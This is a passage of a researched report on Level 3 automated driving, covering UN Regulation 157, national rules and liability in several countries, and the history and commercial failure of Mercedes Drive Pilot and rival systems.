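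The car must choose the stopping place that reduces the risk most in the circumstances. If it can change lanes by itself, this place may be the hard shoulder. A system limited to 60 km/h doesn't need that ability, so it may stop in its own lane, as Audi's would have done.

When a driver responds to a takeover request, the car must confirm that they are attentive as well as holding the wheel, for example by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Otherwise the driver has to override the system by steering, or by using a pedal while holding the wheel. This precaution is sensible because drivers in the takeover experiments reached for the wheel so early, but a glance at the road is still a weak test of whether a driver understands the situation.

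Once the driver has control, the car may not switch automatically to a Level 2 mode that keeps steering, because drivers could wrongly believe that the car was still handling the lane and relax again. The car may only reduce its steering support gradually to help them readjust.

### Emergencies

Under Regulation 157, the car must respond to a sudden hazard itself rather than rely on a takeover request. If braking at less than 5 m/s² would not avoid a collision, it must carry out an emergency manoeuvre, using full braking if necessary. It may also swerve, but it may cross a lane marking only if its sensors can check that doing so is safe. If the driver tries to switch the system off during the manoeuvre, the car may delay until the danger has passed. Under SAE's standard, by contrast, a Level 3 system gives up control as soon as the driver asks.

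The sensors of a system approved for 60 km/h must reach at least 46 metres ahead, and those of a system approved for 130 km/h at least 150 metres. These ranges are long enough for the car to stop, but too short to give the driver ten seconds' notice of a stationary obstacle. A car at 130 km/h that first detects a wreck 150 metres ahead has to brake while it is still asking the driver to take over.

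The regulation gives a formula for another vehicle cutting into the lane. The car must avoid the collision if the time to impact, when the intruding wheel is 30 centimetres over the line, exceeds

closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds.

The first term reflects the distance the car needs to brake to the other vehicle's speed at 6 m/s², and the 0.35 seconds allows for its reaction time. If the car is closing at 30 km/h (8.3 m/s), the threshold is 1.04 seconds, or a gap of just under nine metres. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. With less room or less warning, a crash doesn't automatically mean the car has failed the standard, but the car must limit the risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could.

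At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who walks across its path. Above that speed, the regulation requires only strategies that reduce the potential for a collision, presumably because pedestrians should not be on a motorway.

### What the car records

Every approved car carries a data recorder that logs when the system was switched on and off and how the driver ended it. It also logs each takeover request with its cause, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions, stopping manoeuvres and severe failures. Each entry has a date, a time and the software version. Investigators must be able to read the log through the car's standard diagnostic port, even after a serious crash.

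This log can help show roughly who was driving. Its clock need only be accurate to within one second, and a driver can take the wheel and crash in that time, so the recorder must preserve the order of events that share a timestamp. The log does not have to include video or what the driver was looking at, so it may not show whether the driver saw the hazard.

### Faster driving and lane changes

The original rule capped the system at 60 km/h. In June 2022 the UN forum raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes. Above 60 km/h, the car must be able to change lanes during a stopping manoeuvre, so that it doesn't have to halt in fast traffic.

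The car may make an ordinary lane change only for a reason, such as a slower vehicle ahead, and should try not to make anyone brake. If braking is unavoidable, an approaching driver must not have to brake harder than 3 m/s² to stay at least one second behind. The car must also assume that a vehicle is approaching from just beyond the range of its rear sensors, travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower.

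That assumption may not hold on German motorways, where some stretches have no speed limit. A Level 3 car at 130 km/h needs roughly 51 metres of clear road behind it to change lanes in front of a car doing 160 km/h, but about 150 metres if the other car is doing 220 km/h. *UN R157* (2025), an entry on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, records an amendment that restricts these lane changes to roads where the system can "assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle". Thirty-seven parties voted for the amendment and none against.

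### Why countries still have to act

The forum's vote does not by itself allow anyone to use a Level 3 car, because Regulation 157 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members can decline any regulation when it enters into force or leave it unapplied until they are ready. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties that apply it, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not China, Canada or the United States. The 130 km/h limit likewise took effect only in countries "which decide to apply it", according to the UN's 2022 announcement, as reprinted by the trade site Rocking Robots.

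Countries that apply the regulation accept each other's approvals, so a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat the whole process in each one. But the regulation leaves driver behaviour to other rules, and it requires the system to obey the traffic law of the country it is in. Unless a country has changed its traffic law, as Germany did in 2017, it could therefore accept a Level 3 car for sale while still fining the owner for watching a film.

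Differences in traffic law also make the technical work harder, since one national authority may approve a system that will run in twenty countries. A proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would require the approving authority to consult its counterparts in those countries at least 30 days before granting approval.

### The wider UN rule of 2026

On 24 June 2026 the same forum adopted rules for automated driving in general, including cars with no driver. UN News called them the first global regulations for fully autonomous systems in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). China, the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan developed the technical rules together, according to People's Daily Online's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

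The forum passed matching requirements under two agreements. The version under the 1958 agreement, Regulation 185, will bring mutual recognition of approvals but was not yet in force in early December 2026. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), the parties have six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do, which means at least 13 of the 62. None voted against it in June, and a UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to take effect in January 2027.

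The United States, China and Canada voted for the other version, a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement that does not provide for mutual recognition. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each signatory is then expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the regulation, but can notify the forum that it is unable to do so. The vote therefore gives an American manufacturer no right to sell a Level 3 car.

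Unlike Regulation 157, the new rule relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, a reasoned safety case, and monitoring after sale than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the working group's co-chair in minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This allows it to cover city streets and driverless taxis, where nobody could list every situation in advance. It also leaves more to approval authorities' judgment.

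The new rule keeps Level 3 under another name. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explainer from a vehicle-security company, distinguishes features that need a fallback user (ADSF-1) from those that do not (ADSF-2). An ADSF-1 car must check that the user is ready before handing over control, and it must bring itself to a safe state if the user does not respond. Regulation 157 will remain in use alongside the new rule. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists a proposal to exempt lane-keeping systems already approved under the new rule, so that manufacturers would not need both approvals.

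### Germany, Japan, the United States and China

When the German parliament amended the Road Traffic Act in 2017, Level 3 cars had no approval route. Regulation 157 later provided one, and the German authority used it to approve the Mercedes system. The Act requires the car to store the time and position of each change of control between driver and system.

From April 2020, Japanese law let drivers use a handheld phone while a Level 3 system was running, provided they could take over immediately. The transport ministry approved Honda's traffic-jam system under national standards that November. Honda leased out 100 cars equipped with it from March 2021. Japan now applies Regulation 157 as well.

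The US federal government does not approve cars before they are sold. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if something proves dangerous. No federal standard is specific to Level 3, so the states decide whether such cars may operate. Nevada relies on the manufacturer's certification that its car meets state requirements. California requires the manufacturer to get a deployment permit from the state's motor vehicle department and to have $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee. The car must also be able to stop if the operator doesn't respond to an alert about a system failure. Level 2 systems don't need a deployment permit, which is one reason they reach American customers much sooner.

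China has been issuing narrow permits while it writes a national rule. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved two Level 3 cars for a pilot. A Changan car could drive itself in traffic jams at up to 50 km/h on specified roads in Chongqing, and BAIC's Arcfox could drive itself at up to 80 km/h on specified roads in Beijing. Designated companies operated the cars, so the permits did not amount to approval for general sale to private drivers.

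The ministry said in late June 2026 that it had finished drafting a mandatory national standard and was taking it through approval. According to *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026), a report on the Beijing news site 千龙网, the standard covers the core of the UN technical rule but adds separate, detailed minimum requirements for Level 3 and Level 4. It also includes user training and information to prevent misuse, and a uniform set of test scenarios. China would thus keep the distinction between the two levels in binding law.

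### Who answers for a crash

Liability can mean being fined or prosecuted for bad driving, or having to compensate an injured person. A rule that protects the driver from a fine doesn't necessarily decide who pays the injured person.

German law keeps compensation fairly simple for the victim. The registered keeper of a car is liable for most harm it causes, regardless of fault, and the keeper's insurer pays. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect in the system caused the crash. The driver can avoid personal liability by showing they were not at fault, which should be possible if they were using the system as intended and it gave no warning. This would be much harder for a driver who ignored a takeover request or an obvious sign that something was wrong.

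Japan similarly compensates victims through the owner's compulsory insurance and leaves the insurer to pursue the manufacturer. In both countries, the victim doesn't have to prove how the software failed. The insurer and manufacturer, which can afford experts, argue over that instead.

In the United States, liability depends mostly on state law rather than a single national rule, and a victim may sue the driver for negligence, the manufacturer for a defective product, or both. California's statute defines the person in the driver's seat as the vehicle's "operator" even when the technology is driving. That does not by itself make the person negligent, since the manufacturer had told them they could look away, so a court would have to decide whether they were.

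It is also unclear how courts would judge the car. They could compare it with a careful human driver, which would make a claim after an ordinary rear-end collision fairly simple. Or they could require proof of a design defect, which could cost more than the damage in a minor crash. Liability is even harder to assign in the seconds after a takeover request, because the car is still driving but the person already has a duty to act. A carmaker's public promise to accept responsibility helps its customers, but it does not bind a court in a claim brought by someone else, and its terms may exclude a driver who responded late.

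Responsibility is clearer on paper at Level 2, where the UN rule leaves it with the driver however much the car assists. Manufacturers can still be found liable, though. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash that happened with Autopilot on, and awarded about $243 million against the company.

### The British "user-in-charge"

The United Kingdom has tried to settle these questions in advance by giving the person a new legal role. Section 46 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who is in an authorised automated vehicle and in a position to control it, but not controlling it, while an authorised feature is engaged. This role is close to SAE's fallback-ready user, except that the user-in-charge has to be in the vehicle. The definition also has consequences in criminal law.

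While the feature drives, the user-in-charge may claim immunity from offences that arise from how the car is driven. The law firm Shakespeare Martineau's review, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, explains that primary responsibility passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", such as the manufacturer. If the car speeds or runs a red light, that company must answer for it. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* notes that the company must be of good repute and have the money to meet its obligations. Its name will appear on a public register.

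Despite the immunity, the user must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. The law commissions whose 2022 proposals led to the Act recommended ending the immunity once the time allowed for a takeover has run out. Vehicles with no user-in-charge, such as robotaxis, fall into a separate category, and a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey.

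Drivers cannot yet rely on any of this. The official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, current to 11 June 2026, still marked section 46 as prospective, meaning not in force. The government's *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme* gives 2027 as the target for implementing the Act. Most of the permit scheme for automated passenger services already took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* reports that restrictions on marketing driver assistance as self-driving will take effect on 7 January 2027.

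A separate statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation, and Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) lists it as already in force. When an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay and can then claim against whoever was at fault. Britain therefore has a rule in force for compensating victims of Level 3 crashes, but the rule that would protect the person in the driver's seat from prosecution is still to come.

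### Why Level 3 costs more to sell than Level 2

A Level 3 manufacturer pays for things that a Level 2 manufacturer can leave to the driver. The car has to detect obstacles far enough ahead to stop by itself, monitor the driver, record each handover and cope with its own failures. The manufacturer must then prove to an approval authority that the car can do this, and repeat part of the work where traffic laws differ.

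Liability adds a cost that continues after the sale. Suppose, using invented figures, that an insurer expects to pay out $500 a year for the harm a typical motorist causes. If a Level 3 system did a fifth of that motorist's driving and crashed as often per mile, $100 a year in expected claims would shift towards the manufacturer, or $1,500 over 15 years. The true cost could well be lower, because motorways are safer per mile than other roads and a good system should crash less often than a person.

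A manufacturer could easily add an average of that size to the price of a luxury car. It is harder to price in a rare fatal crash that leads to a jury award in the hundreds of millions, or a software fault that affects every car in the fleet at once. The manufacturer also has few past cases from which to estimate either. A Level 2 manufacturer faces some of the same risk, as the Miami verdict showed, but it can always argue that the driver should have been watching, whereas a Level 3 manufacturer has told the driver that they don't have to watch.

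## What was Mercedes Drive Pilot allowed to do, and why was it withdrawn?

Drive Pilot, Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system, was the first to win approval under UN Regulation 157 and the first available to private buyers in the United States. Mercedes-Benz offered it on the S-Class and the electric EQS. It worked only on motorways, by day and in good weather, and until 2025 only in slow traffic. In January 2026 the company left it out of the revised S-Class, saying that customers got too little benefit. Its replacement is a Level 2 system that works in far more places but requires the driver to watch the road.

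### The approvals

Germany's motor authority approved Drive Pilot for the S-Class on 2 December 2021, according to Hübner's *World's first approval for automatic lane-keeping system* (2021). The system could operate at up to 60 km/h, according to the company's announcement, reprinted in EVTrader's *First internationally valid system approval for conditionally automated driving* (2021). Automotive World reports that German customers could order it from 17 May 2022, for use in heavy traffic on suitable stretches of motorway.

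Nevada then let Mercedes-Benz deploy the system after the company certified its own compliance (Reuters, *Mercedez-Benz to deploy advanced automated driving system in Nevada*, 2023). The certification, which Mercedes-Benz (2023) announced on 26 January, covered dense freeway traffic at up to 40 mph.

California set more detailed terms. On 8 June 2023 its Department of Motor Vehicles issued Mercedes-Benz the first permit to sell or lease cars with an automated driving system to the public (California DMV, 2023). The department also required owners to watch a video about the system before Mercedes-Benz activated it.

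In Germany, Mercedes-Benz won approval in December 2024 for Drive Pilot to run at up to 95 km/h, and it planned to start selling the faster version early in 2025. In its announcement, *Approved* (2024), the company promised owners of existing cars a free update and said it needed no new parts.

| Approval | Top speed | Roads | Other published limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, December 2021 | 60 km/h | Suitable motorway sections | Heavy traffic |
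| Nevada, January 2023 | 40 mph (64 km/h) | Suitable freeway sections | Heavy traffic |
| California, June 2023 | 40 mph (64 km/h) | Highways in the Bay Area, Central Valley, Los Angeles, Sacramento and San Diego, plus Interstate 15 to Nevada | Daylight only; no construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog or flooded roads |
| Germany, December 2024 | 95 km/h | The whole 13,191 km Autobahn network | Flowing traffic allowed, "under certain conditions" |

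Drive Pilot never got the higher speed in the United States. Mercedes-Benz told Carscoops in 2025 that American cars remained limited to 60 km/h (37 mph) "pending further regulatory approval".

According to Hawkins in *Mercedes temporarily scraps its Level 3 'eyes-off' driving feature*, Drive Pilot also needed a vehicle in front, readable lane markings, clear weather and good light, and the driver had to leave the headlights and wipers on automatic. It didn't work at night, in the rain, or on any freeway that Mercedes-Benz had not mapped.

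A vehicle in front helps the software because it has just driven over the same piece of road. But it can also hide a hazard further ahead, as in the 2013 BMW experiment. The car can handle that kind of surprise at 60 km/h because it needs little room to stop.

### Sensors, maps and the takeover request

The driver switched Drive Pilot on with two buttons in the steering wheel rim, above where the thumbs rest, which showed when the system was available. The car then controlled its speed and distance and kept to its lane. It could brake for an unexpected hazard or swerve within the lane. It also unlocked functions on the central screen that are normally blocked while driving, so the driver could watch a film or work.

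Mercedes-Benz fitted Drive Pilot cars with more than 35 sensors, including cameras, radar, ultrasonic units and lidar. These work on different physical principles, so glare that interferes with a camera, for example, does not interfere with radar. The company used a rear-window camera and microphones to detect emergency vehicles, and a sensor in the wheel well to detect wet roads.

The car also compared what it sensed with a three-dimensional map that was accurate to centimetres, whereas ordinary navigation maps are accurate to metres. The map included the shape of the road, its signs, and events such as roadworks, and the company updated it over a data link. The car used the map and a precise positioning system to work out which lane it was in.

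The steering, brakes and electrical supply each had a backup, because a driver who is reading cannot take the wheel the instant something breaks. If one failed, its backup kept the car controllable until the driver took over.

A camera watched the driver. According to a June 2023 article on the technology site techyes, the system switched off if drivers covered their faces, and they could not nap or climb into the back.

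When the system reached its limits, the driver had ten seconds to take over while the warnings grew more urgent. If the driver did not respond, the car braked to a stop with its hazard lights on, called the emergency services and unlocked its doors so rescuers could get in. Audi had planned a similar sequence for the A8.

Stopping in the lane is fairly safe in a traffic jam but much less safe in traffic moving at 95 km/h. Under the lane-change rule in Regulation 157, the faster version should have been able to reach the hard shoulder, but Mercedes-Benz's announcement mentions only a controlled stop.

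According to *Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot launched in Germany* (2022), Mercedes-Benz said that it, not the driver, would be legally responsible for a crash that happened while the system was driving. The company developed turquoise lights to show other road users and the police that the car was driving itself, since an officer might otherwise pull over someone reading a book at the wheel. California and Nevada approved the lights for test cars at the end of 2023, and Mercedes-Benz planned to put them on customers' cars from the 2026 model year.

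### How much of a commute it covered

A hypothetical Los Angeles commuter leaves at 7:30 a.m. and drives 24 miles to work. The assumed traffic speeds were chosen to favour Drive Pilot.

| Part of the trip | Distance | Time | Drive Pilot under the 2023 permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to the freeway | 3 miles | 9 min | No: city streets |
| Freeway, flowing at 60 mph | 8 miles | 8 min | No: too fast |
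| Freeway, heavy traffic averaging 24 mph | 10 miles | 25 min | Yes, while speeds stay under the limit |
| Freeway roadworks | 1 mile | 3 min | No: construction zone |
| Freeway to the office | 2 miles | 6 min | No: city streets |

The system could drive for at most 25 of the 51 minutes. Heavy traffic stops and then runs at 45 mph for a while, rather than moving at a steady 24 mph, and the car has to hand control back each time traffic speeds up. If that takes away five minutes, the commuter gets about 20 minutes of free time, split into several periods.

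On the way home at 5:30 pm, the system would be available from roughly mid-March to mid-October. In December the sun sets in Los Angeles before 5 pm, so the commuter would drive the whole way by hand. Over 230 working days this adds up to about 364 usable trips, or 121 hours a year, though rain would reduce the total a little.

At the American subscription price of $2,500 a year, that is about $21 per hour of eyes-off driving. A well-paid S-Class owner might consider that a fair price for an uninterrupted hour to work. Someone whose commute flows freely would get almost no eyes-off driving for the same $2,500.

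With the faster German version, a driver willing to follow a lorry in the slow lane could use the system in ordinary flowing traffic, because limiters hold German lorries to about 90 km/h. On the hypothetical commute, this would add roughly eight minutes of free-flowing motorway to the usable time, though still not after dark.

### What it cost and how many people bought it

In Germany the option cost €5,000 before tax on the S-Class and €7,430 on the EQS, where the price included another assistance package that the system required. Mercedes-Benz did not charge more for the faster version, which still cost €5,950 with tax. Jones (2024) reports in *Mercedes becomes the first automaker to sell autonomous cars in the U.S* that the European packages ran for three years, which makes the annual cost about €2,000.

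American sales began in December 2023. Jones obtained records from California's motor vehicle department showing that, as of 11 April 2024, dealers had 65 equipped cars for sale in the state. One of them had since been sold. Mercedes-Benz would not confirm any sales figures.

That count comes from the first few months, when few people had heard of the system, so it is weak evidence of eventual demand. A better figure comes from Mercedes-Benz USA's *DRIVE PILOT Software Update* (2025), a notice to dealers about a June 2025 update. It lists 114 cars in the United States as due for the update, covering the 2024 and 2025 model years of both models. Some may still have been unsold, and the notice may have missed a few equipped cars that did not need the update.

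Even if all 114 cars had owners who paid the full subscription, Mercedes-Benz would have earned $285,000 a year from them. That would barely pay for a small team of engineers, let alone for maintaining centimetre-accurate maps of freeways in several regions.

Mercedes-Benz sold Drive Pilot for longer in Germany, where drivers could use it on more roads, but the company has not released a comparable count for that country. According to heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift*, only a few customers were willing to pay several thousand euros extra for it, even among buyers of a car that starts at about €121,000.

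### The safety record

Very little public evidence exists on how safely Drive Pilot drove. The June 2025 notice uses the phrase "total recall population", but it describes a service campaign to improve general performance and increase availability, including in some construction zones, and does not mention a safety defect. Mercedes-Benz did not cite a crash when it withdrew the system, and neither Hawkins nor heise online reports one.

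With so few cars, even a crash-free record in the United States would prove almost nothing about Drive Pilot's safety. If all 114 belonged to commuters like the one above, they would cover about 330,000 miles a year with the system on. American drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles, so the fleet could easily go a year without one even if the software drove no better than an average person.

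Drive Pilot's record also leaves the handover problem unresolved. Its owners were the first ordinary customers outside Japan to receive takeover requests from an approved Level 3 car, and Mercedes-Benz will have data on how quickly they responded. It has not published any, so nobody outside the company can compare their response times with those of people in simulators.

### Leaving it out of the revised S-Class

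The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported in January 2026 that the revised S-Class, due at the end of that month, would not have Drive Pilot. Mercedes-Benz confirmed this and described it as a pause. Its spokesman Tobias Mueller told Hawkins, "We don't want to offer a system which customer-wise doesn't have much benefits". He expected another system with much more benefit within two or three years. EVMagz, summarising Handelsblatt, expected the revised EQS to lose the feature too.

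Mercedes-Benz cited middling demand and high production costs, and Mueller blamed the weak demand on the narrow operating conditions. S&P Global (2026) likewise points to limited use and regular deactivation, at a time when BMW was also dropping its Level 3 system. Narrow operating conditions also make the costs harder to recover, because the duplicate brakes and steering, the lidar and the maps cost much the same whether the car drives itself for 20 minutes a day or two hours, and few people drive on roads that suit the system.

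It is harder to establish who set those limits. Dnistran writes in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that regulation limited the system's abilities, and Mercedes-Benz told WardsAuto that certification was complex and had to be repeated state by state. That reasonably explains why an owner in Texas couldn't use it.

Regulation explains much less in Germany. The UN rule has allowed 130 km/h since January 2023, and Mercedes-Benz acknowledged in 2024 that this was the legal limit. Its system had only just won approval for 95 km/h, and the company hoped to reach 130 by the end of the decade. The obstacles were therefore mostly engineering ones, in particular how far ahead the car can reliably detect objects and what it does if the driver does not respond. A low speed and a car in front make a ten-second handover safe enough to approve, but they also confine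 the system to the parts of a journey where it saves the least time relative to the sensors and maps that Mercedes-Benz had to provide.

heise online names the handover itself as part of the commercial problem, since buyers had to be ready to take control again within a few seconds. Mercedes-Benz did not say this, and without usage data it is hard to know how much it mattered to buyers compared with the price.

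Supplier trouble probably played a smaller part in the withdrawal than some reports suggest. Hawkins writes that Mercedes-Benz ended its deal with Luminar, a lidar maker that later filed for bankruptcy, in 2024 because Luminar had failed to meet its requirements. Dnistran writes that the Drive Pilot cars used Luminar's lidar. But in its California announcement, Mercedes-Benz (2023) had named Luminar as a partner for the future 130 km/h version, not for the one it was about to sell. The company also received its 95 km/h approval in December 2024 and kept selling the system through 2025. Losing Luminar most likely delayed the successor, which would have made it harder to justify keeping the slower system.

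The California DMV still listed Mercedes-Benz's permit on 5 November 2026, for daytime driving at up to 40 mph. Its list of exclusions no longer mentions construction zones or heavy rain, which fits the 2025 software update. Dnistran noted in January that it was unclear what would happen to customers who already had the system.

### MB.Drive Assist Pro

Mercedes-Benz replaced Drive Pilot with MB.Drive Assist Pro, which it calls "Level 2++", another trade name that is not in the SAE standard. The system follows a navigation route from start to finish, including lane changes, junctions, traffic lights and dense city traffic, but the driver has to supervise it throughout. In the invented commute, it could steer for all 51 minutes, but the commuter could not read during any of them.

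It is also cheaper. ArenaEV reported in January 2026 that Mercedes-Benz planned to charge $3,950 for three years of it on the CLA, a smaller saloon that many more people can afford. That is about $1,300 a year, roughly half the price of Drive Pilot.

In early December 2026, few Western customers could use the system yet. According to Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO*, it has been on sale in China since the launch of the new CLA and will reach Germany and the United States in the first half of 2027. Mercedes-Benz had earlier promised it in selected German cities by the end of 2026, in *Autonomous Driving*, so the German date has slipped. In the United States, an early-access programme for selected California customers was due to start in December, according to Bierenkoven in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*. Walford expects hands-free motorway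 driving to reach the rest of the country in spring 2027 and the city function to arrive there later.

The motorway function lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at much higher speeds than Drive Pilot reached. It works at up to 85 mph on approved American roads (DeMattia, *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*) and up to 130 km/h in Germany, where it is due at the end of 2026 (Ashby, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*).

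Mercedes drivers may soon be able to go hands-free at twice the speed at which American law let Drive Pilot users look away from the road. The company can offer this because the driver is responsible for catching the system's mistakes. But drivers had the same responsibility in the month-long Volvo trials and the Ford crashes, and they often failed to meet it. Drive Pilot users did not have to watch the road, so in this respect what was expected of them was more realistic than what is expected of drivers using its replacement.

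### Plans for a faster Level 3 system

Mercedes-Benz says it will return to Level 3. It told WardsAuto that it was moving engineers to a future system for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h). Mueller's "two or three years" would put the return in 2028 or 2029, consistent with the earlier target of the end of the decade. However, heise online reported that the company would not commit to a date, and predicted that Level 3 would almost certainly not return in the current S-Class generation.

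Mobility Engineering's *Mercedes Unveils S-Class Amidst Celebrating 140 Years* reported the opposite early in 2026, that the S-Class would have Level 3 by the end of the year. Mercedes-Benz announced only Level 2 launches in November, so the report now seems to reflect a misunderstanding or an abandoned plan.

According to WardsAuto, the new system will mainly need backup steering, brakes and power on top of what MB.Drive Assist Pro already has. It may also need lidar. WardsAuto includes lidar among the present sensors, but Mercedes-Benz lists only ten cameras, five radar units and twelve ultrasonic sensors. Mueller told Hawkins that lidar was necessary because cameras perform poorly in glare and low light. Unless this view changes, a faster Level 3 car will again carry expensive parts that the Level 2 version does without. However, Mueller expected AI to reduce the need for very detailed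 maps, which would lower one cost and let the system work on more roads.

Mercedes-Benz is also working on Level 4. It has begun public road trials of an S-Class robotaxi in Abu Dhabi and is developing a Level 4-ready S-Class with NVIDIA, which supplies its driving computers. In 2024 Markus Schäfer, then its chief technology officer, expected consumers to be able to buy Level 4 by 2030. If both dates held, Mercedes-Benz would have a year or two to sell its faster Level 3 system before it had to compete with a car that needs no takeover.

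## Is Level 3 worth building at all?

Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW gave customers a feature that let them look away from the road, but all three have since stopped offering it. Most of their rivals never offered one. Two Chinese carmakers have permits, but only for a pilot.

| Maker and system | Promise | What reached customers | Cars | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audi A8, Traffic Jam Pilot | July 2017: production from 2018 | Nothing | 0 | Abandoned in April 2020 |
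| Honda Legend, Traffic Jam Pilot | November 2020: launch by end of March 2021 | Leases in Japan from 5 March 2021 | 100 | Out of production; Honda plans a new eyes-off system |
| Mercedes-Benz S-Class and EQS, Drive Pilot | December 2021: approval in Germany | An option in Germany from May 2022 and in two US states from December 2023 | About 114 in the US; unknown in Germany | Left out of the revised S-Class in January 2026 |
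| Genesis G90, Highway Driving Pilot | 2022, then first half of 2023 | Nothing | 0 | Not launched |
| Kia EV9, Highway Driving Pilot | June 2023: launch by end of 2023 | Nothing | 0 | Postponed indefinitely in November 2023 |
| BMW 7 Series, Personal Pilot L3 | November 2023: spring 2024 | An option in Germany from March 2024 | Unknown | Dropped with the 2026 facelift |
| Stellantis, AutoDrive | 2021: launch in 2024 | Nothing | 0 | Shelved by August 2025 |
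| Volvo EX90, unsupervised motorway driving | Gradual introduction, no date | Cars with the sensor but not the function | 0 with the function | Lidar dropped for good in July 2026 |
| Changan and BAIC's Arcfox | December 2025: conditional permits | A pilot run by designated companies | Unknown | Pilot; no general sale to private buyers |

Honda launched the Legend by the end of March 2021, as it had promised (Honda, 2020). It leased out only 100 cars, so the Legend was closer to a public trial than a product. Each car had a list price of 11 million yen, then roughly $100,000 (Honda, 2021). Before the launch, Honda had simulated about 10 million situations and driven test cars 1.3 million kilometres on expressways, or 13,000 kilometres for every car it leased out.

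Honda let the driver watch television or a DVD while the car drove itself through an expressway jam. If the driver ignored the takeover requests, the car could change lanes to reach the hard shoulder. Yet in a footnote to its release, Honda asked drivers to pay "constant attention to your surroundings". The footnote covered the whole package, which included Level 2 functions, but a customer could easily have wondered whether it also applied while watching a DVD in the jam.

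Hyundai Motor Group ran into engineering trouble before any customer could use its Level 3 system. In November 2022, Seomideum reported in *'Autonomous Driving Level 3' Genesis G90 Launch Delayed* that the group had moved the Level 3 version of its flagship saloon from 2022 to the first half of 2023. A year later Kia, Hyundai's sister brand, removed a Level 3 option for speeds up to 80 km/h from the EV9's catalogue because of technical limitations, according to Asia Economy's *Shepherd Hyundai-Kia?* In October 2025, Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai hits a pothole on the road to robotaxis* still attributed the feature's absence from both cars to technological limitations. Hyundai Motor Group's *Hyundai Motor, Kia and NVIDIA Expand Strategic Partnership* (2026) describes its current plan as covering "Level 2 and above".

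Stellantis, which owns Jeep, Peugeot and Fiat, said in February 2025 that its Level 3 system was ready for deployment. According to three people familiar with the programme, the company then shelved it because of high costs, technical challenges and doubts about demand (Reuters, *Stellantis shelves Level 3 driver-assistance program as it downscales software ambitions*, 2025). A spokesperson mentioned only "limited market demand" and said the technology was still available. The three sources' account seems more complete, since a company with a finished system that was cheap to install would probably have tried to sell it despite limited demand.

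Volvo rejected Level 3 in 2017 but later promised something close to it. It built a roof-mounted lidar into the electric EX90, and a spokesperson told InsideEVs that unsupervised driving would arrive gradually on certain highways with barriers. InsideEVs compared the plan to Drive Pilot. Volvo never released the software. It has now abandoned the lidar and is compensating owners, paying NOK 18,000 (about $1,900) per car in Norway, according to Electrek's *Volvo drops lidar for good on EX90 and ES90, pays owner compensation* (2026).

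### What it costs and what buyers notice

BMW shows the commercial problem most clearly because it has sold both Level 3 and the alternative. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023) announced a system for speeds up to 60 km/h in Germany that, unlike Drive Pilot, also worked in the dark. It cost €6,000. The enthusiast site BMWBlog notes that the system did not work in construction zones, at toll plazas, in rain or in wintry conditions below 3°C.

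The facelifted 7 Series was due to get the Level 2 system from BMW's new iX3. BMWBlog found in BMW's online configurator that the system costs €1,450 in Germany. Drivers must watch the road, but they can take their hands off the wheel on motorways at up to 130 km/h. The car changes lanes when the driver confirms with a glance, and it recognises traffic lights in town. This system helps on most journeys for about a quarter of the price of the Level 3 system, which let drivers read a book in some traffic jams.

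Joachim Post, BMW's head of research and development, said in March 2026 that demand for Level 3 was not yet high enough to make it profitable, according to S&P Global. He added that BMW would pursue it if a viable business model emerged. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) describes Level 3 as expensive and useful in only a few situations.

Developing a Level 3 system for motorways costs up to $1.5 billion, roughly double the cost of a Level 2 system for city streets, according to a McKinsey industry survey that Reuters reported in February 2026. At $7,000 per car, a manufacturer would need about 214,000 buyers to recover $1.5 billion if it kept the whole price, or 300,000 if lidar, backup brakes and other parts cost $2,000 per car (an invented figure). A carmaker could spread the development cost over several models and generations, but the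 systems sold so far were options on large luxury cars.

The market research firm ABI Research estimates the return on Mercedes-Benz's new Level 2 system instead. It assumes 35% of buyers pay $3,950 for three years and the parts cost $500 to $600 in every car, whether or not the owner subscribes. That leaves around $800 per car built. If the system cost $750 million to develop, half of McKinsey's upper figure, Mercedes-Benz would recover the money after about 940,000 cars, about 330,000 of them with paying subscribers.

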